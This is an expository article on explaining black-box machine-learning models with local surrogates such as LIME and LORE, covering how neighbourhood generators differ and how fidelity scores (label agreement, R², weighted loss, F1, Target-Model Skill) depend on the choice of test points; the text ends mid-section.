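# Measuring the fidelity of surrogate explanations, and how the choice of test data changes the result

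## Surrogate explanations and the neighbourhoods they are built on

A surrogate explanation uses a simple, readable model to describe how another machine-learning model behaves. The model being explained is called the black box. It can be a neural network, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) or any other system that returns an output for any input but whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. The surrogate is typically a linear model, a decision tree or a short list of rules. An analyst fits it to the black box's outputs and offers its coefficients or rules as the explanation. Whether the explanation is credible depends first on fidelity, which is how closely the two models agree. Measuring fidelity requires choosing a set of inputs on which to compare the models.

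A simple model can seldom match a complicated one everywhere. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, illustrate this with decision trees that imitate a black box over its whole input space. Closer agreement requires a deeper tree with more leaves, which is harder to read. The usual solution is a local surrogate, which has to match the black box only near one input, where the boundary between outputs is often simpler. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the black box's outputs. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

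In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) give the example of a lender's model that refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's record is the target instance, the single input whose prediction someone wants to understand. A linear surrogate would give a number for each feature, showing how much low income or age, for example, pushed the output towards refusal. The surrogate in this example is a decision tree, and the clerk's path through it gives the rule that the model refuses clerks aged 25 or under whose income is 900 or less. The tree's other branches show that an income above 900 or a job other than clerk would reverse the decision. Being over 25 would help only together with a second change, so the method reports only the two routes that need a single change.

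### The common recipe

Local surrogate methods look quite different from one another on paper, but Poyiadzi and colleagues reduce them to one short algorithm. For the refused clerk it runs like this:

1. **Generate points.** A procedure called the generator produces synthetic applicants around the target instance $x$: a 24-year-old with an income of 950, a 21-year-old with 700, and so on. Together they form the fitting neighbourhood.
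2. **Query the black box.** The analyst runs each synthetic applicant $z$ through the lender's model $f$ and records the output $f(z)$, which may be a decision or a probability. Nobody ever lent these applicants money, so there is no real outcome to record.
3. **Weight the points.** Applicants who resemble the clerk count for more. Some methods skip this step.
4. **Fit the surrogate.** From a class of simple models, the analyst picks the one, $g$, whose outputs come closest to the recorded ones.
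5. **Read off the explanation.** Coefficients, a rule or a path through a tree go to the person who wanted to know.

In LIME the third and fourth steps come down to two formulas. Write $D(x,z)$ for the distance between the target instance and a generated point, and $\sigma$ for the kernel width, a setting that controls how quickly weight falls off with distance. As Knab and colleagues give it, in slightly simpler notation here, the weight is

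$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the surrogate is the linear model with the smallest value of

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2.$$

A synthetic applicant one kernel width away from the clerk has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. If the black box puts the nearer applicant's chance of refusal at 0.8 and the surrogate puts it at 0.6, the squared gap is 0.04, which adds about 0.015 to the sum after weighting. The same gap at the farther applicant adds less than 0.001, so it has little effect on the fit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) gives the general form of the problem, which also includes a penalty on complexity. The penalty favours the simpler of two surrogates that fit about equally well.

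Querying the black box and fitting the surrogate are routine. The methods differ in which points they generate and how they weight them. These amount to a single choice, because halving the weight of a point has the same effect, on average, as drawing points of that kind half as often. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, use this equivalence to treat LIME's weights as part of its neighbourhood. They also show that eight popular explanation methods all approximate the black box locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error.

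### Four generators

LIME's generator needs the least information. According to the documentation of the lime package, which implements the method, the generator draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, and each categorical feature according to how often its categories occur there. It draws every feature separately, so a synthetic applicant's income is unrelated to their age. From the target instance and these summary statistics, it produces 5,000 weighted points by default. The surrogate is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, and the user sees the coefficients.

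The literature does not describe this generator consistently. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a normal distribution centred on the target instance, while *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) calls it uniform random sampling. In the package, the default is a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data. Users have to switch on an option to centre it on the target, as Lahiri and Edakunni did in their experiments. Under the default, the points are not local to the target, so any locality in the explanation comes from the weights.

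Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) because they thought random points were a poor way to find where a black box changes its output. LORE instead generates points with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. It starts with copies of the target instance and runs for ten rounds. In each round it keeps the candidates with the highest fitness score, swaps two feature values between some pairs of them (crossover), and replaces some values with others drawn at random from the data (mutation). For example, crossover might swap the job and the amount wanted between a 25-year-old clerk who wants 10,000 and owns a car and a 30-year-old in another job who wants 5,000 and has no car. One result would be a 25-year-old in the other job who wants 5,000 and owns a car.

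The fitness score decides what kind of population survives. With $d(x,z)$ for a distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $I[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the score in LORE's first run is

$$I[f(z)=f(x)]+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-I[z=x].$$

A synthetic applicant at distance 0.1 from the clerk scores 1.9 if the black box refuses this applicant too, and 0.9 if it grants the loan. An exact copy of the clerk scores 1, because the last term cancels the benefit of being close. The first run therefore fills up with near neighbours who have the same outcome as the clerk. The second run reverses the first term, so the near neighbour scores 1.9 if the loan is granted, and any applicant with a different outcome from the clerk's outranks every applicant with the same one. Each run supplies half of the fitting neighbourhood, so the full set is balanced, with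 points on both sides of the decision boundary. LORE fits a decision tree to these points without weighting them, then reads off the rule and the reversing changes described above.

Of the four generators, only LORE queries the black box while generating points. If the lender replaces its model, LORE produces a different set of points for the same clerk, while the other three still draw from the same distribution.

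Lahiri and Edakunni criticised both LIME and LORE for generating synthetic points that do not look like the data around the target. Their method, LMTE (Linear Model Tree Explanations), trains a CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, on the target's nearest records in the training data (20 in the main experiments). One part of the network produces artificial records and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training continues until the artificial records are hard to spot. Because the network works on whole records, it can capture how features vary together, which LIME's generator cannot. The analyst then draws as many new records as needed (500 in the experiments) and queries the black box on them.

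The surrogate in LMTE is a linear model tree, a decision tree with a separate linear model in each leaf. The user gets the path to the leaf, which defines where the explanation applies, and the coefficients in that leaf. In a demonstration on 10,000 records from the lending company LendingClub, the path for one applicant required more than 3.5 accounts opened in the past 24 months and a credit-utilisation figure of no more than 81.4. The applicant's figure was 78. If it had been above 81.4, another leaf with other leading features would have applied. Twenty records are very few for training two neural networks, and Lahiri and Edakunni do not compare the artificial records with the obvious alternative of reusing the 20 real ones.

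The fourth approach reuses real records. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, took the 150 training records nearest to each target instance and sampled from them with replacement to build a neighbourhood of 1,500 points, including the target. Every point is a real person's record, with all features in the combination in which they occurred. Burger left the rest of LIME unchanged, including its weighted ridge regression surrogate, because the aim was a controlled comparison and not a new explainer. Resampling cannot produce an impossible applicant, but it also adds no information about possible applicants missing from the records, since 1,500 draws from 150 records only repeat each one about ten times.

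The generators also differ in who could use them. Resampling and CTGAN require the training records, which a lender may refuse to show an outside auditor. LIME can run on summary statistics instead. Guidotti and colleagues assume no access to the training data, only some knowledge of the range and distribution of each feature. In their experiments, they took those distributions from the records they were explaining.

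### One applicant, two features

An invented example with only age and income shows how far apart the four clouds can lie. Suppose that all applicants are clerks and that the black box exactly follows the tree in Guidotti and colleagues' example. It refuses applicants aged 25 or under who earn 900 or less, and older applicants who earn 1,500 or less. On a chart with age along the bottom and income up the side, the boundary is a step that rises from 900 to 1,500 at age 25. The clerk is 22 and earns 800, just below the lower part of the step. Suppose also that the average applicant is 40 and earns 1,800, with standard deviations of 12 years and 600, and that older applicants tend to earn more.

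| Generator | Surrogate | Where the points fall | Share the black box refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default centre | Weighted linear model | A wide oval around age 40 and income 1,800, with the clerk near its lower left edge | 28%, before weighting |
| LIME, centred on the target | Weighted linear model | The same oval moved onto the clerk; about 9% of the points have a negative income | 69%, before weighting |
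| LORE | Decision tree | Two clumps near the clerk, one on each side of the 900 line | 50%, by design |
| CTGAN on 20 neighbours | Linear model tree | A small cloud of new points that slopes upward, as the real records do | Close to the share among the 20 |
| Resampling of 150 neighbours | Weighted linear model | Real records only, over a wider area than the 20 cover | Close to the share among the 150 |

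About nine in ten of LIME's default points represent people over 25, for whom the threshold is 1,500. The weights give more influence to points near the clerk, but a single straight line still has to compromise between the two thresholds if both carry any weight. LORE's points cluster around the lower threshold, because the smallest change that reverses the clerk's refusal is a slightly higher income, and few lie near the upper one. The points from the last two generators depend on the lender's files. If the files contain few young clerks who earn more than 900, those points will include few granted loans, and the surrogate will have little data from which to learn where the threshold lies.

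Published plots show the same divergence. In *On the overlooked issue*, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, marked one target instance and drew the neighbourhoods of several surrogate methods around it. The neighbourhoods have very little in common, although the black box and the target are identical in every panel. Two other papers plot the points LORE generates, and their descriptions seem to contradict each other. Guidotti and colleagues set the points beside uniformly random ones and praise how densely they cover the region of the boundary. Lahiri and Edakunni plot LORE's points for a different two-feature problem and find them noisy, scattered and unrepresentative of the local data. Both descriptions can be right, because Guidotti and colleagues want points that reveal the boundary, while Lahiri and Edakunni want points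 that resemble the training records.

### What fidelity leaves out

Fidelity is agreement between the surrogate and the black box on a stated test neighbourhood, the set of points used to compare them. These points need not come from the generator that supplied the fitting neighbourhood. Accuracy is agreement with real outcomes, such as who repays a loan. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong about young clerks and, as Burger notes, reproduce its errors. Stability is whether the explanation stays the same when the analyst repeats the procedure with fresh random points. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos score it by how closely the repeated explanations resemble one another. Plausibility is whether the explanation looks sensible to the reader, which it may do even when the black box responded to something else.

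Surrogate explanations can change while their average fidelity stays the same. For each of 250 targets in a census dataset, Burger drew a second sample from the same 150 neighbours and fitted the surrogate again. The average disagreement with the black box on nearby held-out records was 0.00642 both times, but for 8% of the targets a different feature now had the largest coefficient, which changed the "most important reason" for those people.

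### Why no neighbourhood is the correct one

The clerk has no true neighbourhood for the generators to reconstruct, so they can't be ranked by how close they come to it. Neither the dataset nor the black box specifies which applicants are relevant to the clerk. Guidotti and colleagues state that the neighbourhood "is not given" and that the method has to generate it as part of the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhood controls where the surrogate imitates the black box, and therefore what the explanation means. "Low income led to the refusal" means that the black box's output changes with income in a certain way among applicants of a certain kind, and the generator determines which applicants those are.

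Han and colleagues give the point a mathematical form, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\ell$ measure the error of a surrogate at a point, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models on offer. Define

$$d(f,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\max_{z}\;\ell(f,g,z),$$

which is the worst error of the simple model whose worst error is smallest. However small a surrogate's error on its own neighbourhood, the theorem says, there is another neighbourhood on which its maximum error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. The reason is almost immediate. No model in the class can keep its error below $d$ everywhere, so every surrogate has a bad spot, and a neighbourhood that includes the bad spot is all the proof requires. When the black box is itself a simple model, $d$ is zero and the theorem has no force. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation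 before naming a neighbourhood.

The theorem does not show that reasonable neighbourhoods of the same target can conflict, because the second neighbourhood could lie far from the clerk, among applicants nobody would think of comparing. Evidence for that has to come from experiments, and *Understanding surrogate explanations*, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, reports a small one. On the interlocking crescents, they drew circles of different sizes around a single target, filled each with 2,000 uniformly random points and fitted a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities) to each. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. If that feature were income, the applicant would learn from one explanation that earning more helps and from the other that it hurts, even though each would fairly describe the region on which the analyst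 fitted it.

In lending, neighbourhoods of real or realistic records seem to deserve priority for some purposes but not others. Poyiadzi and colleagues imagine a customer who was denied credit and a regulator examining the same model. The regulator wants to know whether the model discriminates, which is largely a matter of how it treats the people who actually apply. The customer wants to know what separates their case from those of similar customers who got the loan. For this, a neighbourhood like LORE's, with refused and granted applicants close together, looks more useful, even if some of those applicants are invented. An engineer testing how the model handles strange inputs needs points that resemble no record. Burger likewise holds that no single neighbourhood suits every purpose, and separates explanations of behaviour among plausible records from explanations that probe hypothetical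 changes.

Generators can still be criticised for failing at their intended job. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that LIME's default kernel width follows a rule of thumb based on the number of features, and may miss the local behaviour it is meant to capture. They say that LORE explores the boundary thoroughly but does not make clear what "local" means. Their larger complaint is that researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem, so users cannot trace an explanation back to the need it serves. To illustrate this, they explained one prediction for a randomly chosen person in a census dataset with both LIME and KernelSHAP, a method that divides credit among features by a formula from game theory. The two explanations conflicted, and the user had no principled way to choose between them because neither method comes with a precise statement of the question it answers.

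## How a fidelity score is computed

A fidelity score is a single number that measures how closely a surrogate matches its black box, usually averaged over many target instances. The calculation is simple, and the result depends mostly on which inputs the analyst tests the models on and which kind of output the analyst compares.

### The procedure

1. Select the target instances. *Choice: how many, and which.* Lahiri and Edakunni set aside 25 records from each dataset. Guidotti and colleagues set aside a fifth of the records.
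2. Fit a surrogate for each target and draw test points. *Choice: the generator, the size of the region, the number of points, and whether to reuse the fitting points or draw new ones.* Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE's decision tree on the points that had trained it. In one experiment, Burger drew 3,000 points to fit each surrogate and another 4,500 to test it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 synthetic test points within a fixed radius.
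3. Query both models on every test point. *Choice: labels, probabilities or, for a black box that predicts a quantity, the raw numbers.*
4. Score the agreement around each target. *Choice: the formula, and whether nearby points count for more.*
5. Combine the scores of all the targets. *Choice: mean or median.* Lahiri and Edakunni report the mean for classification and the median for regression.

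Scores in the same paper can be hard to compare if each method is evaluated on different points. The experiments in *ABLE* (2025), which presents an alternative to LIME, keep evaluation points separate from fitting points, but they draw each method's evaluation points from that method's own sampling procedure.

### Seven scores for the same five points

Suppose an analyst tests a surrogate for the refused clerk on five synthetic applicants. Each output is a probability of refusal, and 0.5 or more counts as a refusal.

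| Applicant | Distance from the clerk, in kernel widths | Black box | Surrogate | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| E | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The simplest score is label agreement, the share of test points to which both models give the same label. For test points $z_1,\dots,z_n$, with $y_f$ and $y_g$ for the labels from the black box and the surrogate, it is

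$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I[y_f(z_i)=y_g(z_i)].$$

The models differ only on applicant D, so agreement is 80%. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) applies the same formula to points inside a sphere around the target, and the radius is an explicit setting.

Mean squared disagreement uses the size of each gap:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(z_i)-f(z_i)\bigr)^2.$$

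The mean squared error here is 0.018. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is 0.13, which is on the same scale as the probabilities. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports fidelity as RMSE.

Neither 0.018 nor 0.13 means much until one knows how much the black box's own outputs vary. If they barely move, a surrogate can come close to all of them without tracking any change. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, therefore divides by their variance. With $\bar f$ for the mean of the black box's outputs on the test points,

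$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2}.$$

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, a study of how LIME behaves at different kernel widths, describe $R^2$ as the usual measure of fidelity. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the best constant prediction, and negative values, which have no lower limit, mean that it does worse. For the five applicants, $R^2$ is 0.65. The lime package returns an $R^2$ with its fitted surrogate, but computes it only on the fitting neighbourhood, so it does not test the surrogate on new points.

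Lahiri and Edakunni's score for regression is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the black box's outputs, $s_f$. It contains the same information as $R^2$, because squaring it gives the fraction in the formula above:

$$R^2=1-\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{s_f}\right)^2.$$

The ratio for the five applicants is 0.59, so $R^2$ is $1-0.59^2 = 0.65$. A ratio above 1 corresponds to a negative $R^2$, which means the surrogate is worse than predicting the mean. Some values in Lahiri and Edakunni's tables are above 1. Their ratio of 0.83 for LIME on a forest-fire dataset is equivalent to an $R^2$ of only 0.31, but a reader used to $R^2$ could mistake it for a good score.

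The conversion works for their medians, because the same target is in the middle of the 25 on both scales, but it fails for means. For example, two targets with ratios of 0.2 and 1.8 have a mean ratio of 1, which converts to an $R^2$ of 0, but their $R^2$ values are 0.96 and −2.24, with a mean of −0.64.

LIME's weighted squared loss, the weighted sum of squared gaps that its surrogate minimises during fitting, can also serve as a test score. For the five applicants it is 0.039. This sum grows with the number of test points, so comparing samples of different sizes requires dividing it by the total weight, which gives 0.024. The loss also doesn't show whether the surrogate does better than a constant. Gaudel and colleagues found that a very small kernel width puts almost all the weight on the target itself. A constant can match a single point perfectly, so a surrogate whose coefficients are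 all zero can then have a loss close to zero. LIME produced such a surrogate on a wine dataset when they set the width to 0.1.

A weighted $R^2$ restores the comparison by applying the weights to both sums in the fraction. The last column of the next table gives the scores of a constant surrogate that outputs 0.6, the black box's mean, for everyone.

| Score | Better when | Surrogate | Constant 0.6 |
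|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | higher | 80% | 60% |
| Mean squared disagreement | lower | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| RMSE | lower | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| RMSE divided by standard deviation | lower | 0.59 | 1 |
| $R^2$ | higher | 0.65 | 0 |
| Weighted squared loss | lower | 0.039 | 0.091 |
| Weighted $R^2$ | higher | 0.08 | −1.13 |

The fall from 0.65 to 0.08 comes entirely from the weights. Applicant A has nearly half of the total weight, and the surrogate's output for A is off by 0.2. Applicants D and E, who account for half of the black box's variation, now have very little weight. The constant scores so badly because the weighted mean of the black box's outputs is 0.77, not 0.6.

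*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) averages a weighted $R^2$ over all its test cases and defines the constant in the denominator as the average output over the neighbourhood. The $R^2$ for the five applicants is 0.57 if this is the plain average and 0.08 if it is the weighted average.

### When one label dominates

Label agreement doesn't adjust for how easy the test is. If the black box refuses 95 of 100 test applicants, a surrogate that ignores its input and always answers "refuse" agrees with the black box on 95% of them. But it contains no information about what separates the five successful applicants from the rest, which is what the refused clerk wants to know.

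A second surrogate finds three of the five successful applicants and wrongly grants loans to two unsuccessful ones. It makes four errors where the constant makes five, so its agreement is 96%. The gain of one percentage point understates the improvement, because the second surrogate makes a fifth fewer errors and has learned something about where the boundary lies.

Guidotti and colleagues score LORE's fidelity by the F1 measure instead. F1 treats one label as the positive one and combines precision (how many of the surrogate's positives are right) with recall (how many of the black box's positives the surrogate finds). With $TP$ for positives on which the models agree, $FP$ for positives that only the surrogate assigns and $FN$ for those that only the black box assigns,

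$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 helps only if the rare label is the positive one. When "grant" is positive, the constant surrogate scores 0 and the second surrogate scores 0.60. When "refuse" is positive, their scores are again nearly equal, at 0.974 and 0.979.

*DeforestVis* (2023), which describes a visual tool for surrogate models, warns that accuracy and $R^2$ may both be inadequate when the data are imbalanced or when some errors are more serious than others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) also notes that imbalance could affect how sensitive fidelity measures are, and advises choosing a measure that suits the setting where people will use the model.

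For local surrogates, the label imbalance depends on the generator as well as the black box. In the invented lending example with only age and income, a surrogate that always predicts the more common label would score 72% on points from LIME's default generator, 69% when the analyst centres that generator on the clerk, and 50% on LORE's points. A score of 90% would therefore mean 64% fewer errors than this constant surrogate on LIME's default points, but 80% fewer on LORE's.

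Scores for predicted quantities can have the same weakness. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity for regression as one minus the average relative gap, which is the difference between the two predictions divided by the larger of them in absolute value. Suppose a black box values every house in a neighbourhood at between 200,000 and 220,000. A surrogate that always predicts 210,000 scores above 0.95, even though it doesn't show why the black box values some houses higher than others.

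### Target-Model Skill

Burger proposes a general remedy. Weather forecasters have long used skill scores, which measure how far a forecast improves on a simple reference such as the long-run average. Target-Model Skill applies the idea to surrogates. The analyst names a reference predictor $r$, compares it with the black box on the same test points, and computes

$$\mathrm{TMS}(g;r)=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(g)}{\mathrm{MSE}(r)}.$$

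A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees exactly with the black box, 0 means it disagrees as much as the reference does, and a negative value means it disagrees more. The score is undefined when the reference matches the black box exactly. This can happen with a constant reference if the black box's output is constant over the test neighbourhood, as it may be for a random forest, whose output changes in steps.

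The formula works for the 100 applicants if "refuse" is coded as 1 and "grant" as 0. The constant surrogate has a skill of 0 against a reference that always refuses, despite its 95% agreement, and the second surrogate has a skill of 0.2. Their skills fall to −0.05 and 0.16 against a reference that always outputs the mean, 0.95, because this has a slightly smaller squared error than always outputting 1. The score therefore also depends on the choice of reference, though that choice is visible.

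Target-Model Skill equals $R^2$ when the reference is the mean of the black box's outputs on the test points. Burger instead used the mean on the fitting points, which an analyst can calculate before drawing any test data. The two means hardly differ if fitting and test points come from the same distribution, but they can differ greatly if the test points come from only a small part of the neighbourhood. Suppose the black box's outputs average 0.5 near the target, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.7 over the whole fitting neighbourhood. The constant 0.7 then has a squared disagreement of 0.05 near the target. A surrogate with a disagreement of 0.02 has a skill of 0.6, but its $R^2$ on those points is −1. It is closer to the black box's outputs than the neighbourhood-wide average is, but not as close as the local average, so a positive skill near the target need not mean that the surrogate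 follows the black box's changes there.

The reference can also be a model instead of a constant. For example, comparing the local surrogate with a single linear model fitted to the whole dataset would show how much local fitting improves fidelity.

The score also depends on whether skill is calculated before or after averaging. Burger calculated skill for each target and then averaged. If the surrogate's disagreement around one target is 0.01 and the reference's is 0.10, the skill is 0.9. If the disagreements around another target, where the black box is almost flat, are 0.002 and 0.001, the skill is −1. The average skill is −0.05, but pooling the disagreements first gives 0.88. Averaging by target gives every explained person equal influence, but lets a few nearly flat neighbourhoods dominate the result. Reporting the median or the full spread of scores would reveal this.

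### Why squared disagreement

When both models output probabilities, the squared gap between them measures a difference in forecast accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Burger treats the black box's probability as if it were the true chance of the event and calculates how much worse the surrogate's forecasts would score.

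At one input, let the black box output $p$ and the surrogate $q$. The event happens with probability $p$, so the surrogate's expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The black box's own expected score is $p(1-p)$, which is due to chance and can't be removed by any forecast. The surrogate's expected score is higher by $(q-p)^2$, the squared disagreement between the two. Forecasters call this difference regret.

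Suppose the black box's probabilities are exactly right. If it gives an applicant a 0.8 chance of refusal and the surrogate gives 0.6, their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.20, where lower is better. The difference, called the regret, is 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two probabilities. The average squared disagreement over the test points is therefore the average regret from forecasting with the surrogate instead of the black box.

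The forecasting interpretation also requires the surrogate to output probabilities. LIME's usual ridge regression can output numbers below 0 or above 1, so for those surrogates Burger reports squared disagreement without that interpretation.

### Hard labels and probabilities

Burger calls a class decision without its probability a hard label. Two applicants with black-box probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both get the hard label 1, although the first is almost at the threshold and the second is far from it.

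If the surrogate outputs 0.51 where the black box outputs 0.99, the labels agree perfectly despite a squared gap of 0.23. If it outputs 0.49 where the black box outputs 0.51, the prediction counts as a complete error under label agreement, although the squared gap is only 0.0004. A surrogate could give every clearly refused applicant a 0.51 probability of refusal and still reach 100% label agreement. But whether the refusal was narrow or overwhelming may be the most useful part of the explanation for an applicant.

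An analyst can choose between hard labels and probabilities separately for fitting a surrogate and for scoring it. In LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues allow the black box's output to be either a probability or a yes-or-no indicator, though the lime package expects probabilities from classifiers. Burger shows that an analyst can fit a logistic regression to hard labels and compare its probabilities with the black box's. Comparing them with hard labels mixes the surrogate's error with the gap between the black box's probability and its label. If a surrogate exactly matches a black-box probability of 0.51, its squared error is zero against the probability but 0.24 against the label. Near their targets, Burger's surrogates had nearly twice as much error when scored against labels as against probabilities.

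It is therefore better to compute fidelity from probabilities when both the black box and the surrogate provide them. An outside auditor who sees only a lender's decisions has to use labels, as does anyone comparing LORE with other methods on the decisions its tree returns. A score computed from labels should be reported with the share of each label.

### Scores for the target alone and for a rule

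Some measures shrink the test neighbourhood to a single point. The *hit* score in Guidotti and colleagues' experiments is 1 if the tree and the black box give the target instance the same label and 0 if they do not:

$$\text{hit}(x)=I[y_f(x)=y_g(x)].$$

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, use a version for numerical outputs, $(g(x)-f(x))^2$, which they call point-fidelity. They report it because earlier work did, and also report mean squared disagreement over a neighbourhood. They repeat a warning that point-fidelity can mislead because it does not test whether the surrogate holds for nearby inputs. For example, a surrogate that outputs $f(x)$ everywhere has perfect point-fidelity but implies that no feature has any effect. Agreement at the target is a sensible minimum requirement, since an explanation of a refusal should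 at least predict a refusal, but it cannot support claims about what would happen if the applicant earned more.

LORE's users see the rules but not the whole tree, so Guidotti and colleagues score the rules separately. Their *l-fidelity* covers only the points that satisfy the rule for the target. For the refused clerk, the tree labels all of these points "refuse", so plain agreement is the share of them that the black box also refuses. If the black box refuses 90 out of 100, agreement is 0.90 and F1, with "refuse" as the positive label, is 0.95.

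*Cl-fidelity* makes the same comparison on points covered by the counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the decision. *C-hit* tests one constructed applicant, such as the same clerk with an income just above 900. The score is 1 if the black box grants this applicant the loan, as the tree predicts.

These last two scores matter most to someone who plans to act on the explanation, and they can be low even when the overall score is high. *Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) reports an average fidelity of 0.98 for LORE on one type of black box, but a cl-fidelity of 0.45.

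### What a paper has to report

Papers use "fidelity" for different scores and differ on whether higher or lower is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses it for the average loss at the explained items themselves and notes that, "somewhat paradoxically", lower fidelity is better. It also tests each surrogate on the five nearest neighbours of its item and calls the average loss "instability". Plumb and colleagues would call a similar quantity "neighbourhood-fidelity", so matching the two papers' scores by name alone would pair different quantities.

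A paper therefore needs to give the formula for its fidelity score and say whether higher or lower scores are better and whether the score compares labels or probabilities. It also has to describe the test points in enough detail for someone else to draw them, including the generator, the region, the number of points and any weights, and say whether the surrogate was fitted to the same points. Burger recommends first deciding which inputs the explanation should cover, then scoring the surrogate on points independent of those used to fit it, both across the neighbourhood and near the target.

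The score also needs a baseline for comparison. For label agreement, this is the share of the most common label. For squared disagreement, it is the score of a named reference or the variance of the black box's outputs. The paper should also report how the targets were selected and combined, and how much the scores vary between them.

*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) measures the fidelity of its own method by label accuracy, on points from that method's generator, and the fidelity of LIME by weighted $R^2$, on points from LIME's generator. The paper concludes that fidelity is high for its own method and low for LIME, whose surrogate explains only 21.7% of the variance in the black box's probabilities. But a surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.217 can still match the black box's label on nearly every point, so these scores cannot show which method is more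 faithful. A valid comparison would apply the same formula to both surrogates on the same test points.

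## Why a surrogate scores well on its own neighbourhood

An own-neighbourhood test compares a surrogate with the black box on points from the same generator that produced the points used to fit it. Surrogates tend to score well on such tests for three reasons. First, the analyst may reuse the fitting points as test points. Second, even new test points come from the distribution for which the fitting procedure picked the best surrogate it could find. Third, some generators produce points on which almost any simple model agrees with the black box.

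Each cause needs its own remedy. Drawing fresh test points avoids reusing the points the surrogate was fitted to, but the distribution may still match and the points may still be easy. Testing on a different distribution removes the advantage of a matched one. The analyst can detect easy points only by scoring several surrogates on the same points, preferably including a trivial one such as a constant.

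### Reusing the fitting points

Suppose the black box has a single input, $f(x)=x^2$, and the surrogate is a straight line. If an analyst generates only two points, $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$, the line $2x-0.75$ passes through both, so its error on them is zero. Over the whole interval from 0 to 2, its mean squared error is 0.096, slightly worse than the 0.089 of the best line for that interval.

The gap shrinks quickly as the number of points grows. If the analyst fits the line by least squares to 50 random points from the interval, the error on fresh points is on average about 0.009 higher than the error on the fitting points, which is a tenth of the best line's error. With 5,000 points, the lime package's default, the difference is about 0.0001. For a linear surrogate with few features and a large sample, testing on the fitting points hardly changes the measured error.

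Testing a decision tree on the points used to fit it can greatly overstate its fidelity, because the tree can keep splitting until every point has its own leaf. If the black box's labels were coin flips, such a tree would match all the labels on the fitting points but only about half on fresh points. Limiting the tree's depth reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that splits the generated points into training, validation and test sets, and they warn that the surrogate can overfit when the points are few. Lahiri and Edakunni scored their linear model tree on its own training data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compute $R^2$ on perturbed samples around each instance, but do not say whether they also fitted the surrogate to those samples. On California house prices they report 0.297 for a linear surrogate, 0.890 for an ordinary decision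 tree and 0.960 for their own neural decision tree, which softens the tree's splits and then adjusts them by gradient descent. If they did fit and score on the same samples, part of that ranking could come from the more flexible surrogates memorising points. However, on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate scored 0.865 and the neural decision tree 0.713, which counts against this explanation.

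### Fresh points from the same distribution

Drawing new test points does not make the test neutral. Write $Q$ for the distribution of the fitting neighbourhood, with any weights included, and let

$$L_Q(g)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(f,g,z)\bigr]$$

be the average loss of a surrogate $g$ on points from $Q$. Han and colleagues define a local surrogate as the member of the class $\mathcal{G}$ that makes this average as small as possible:

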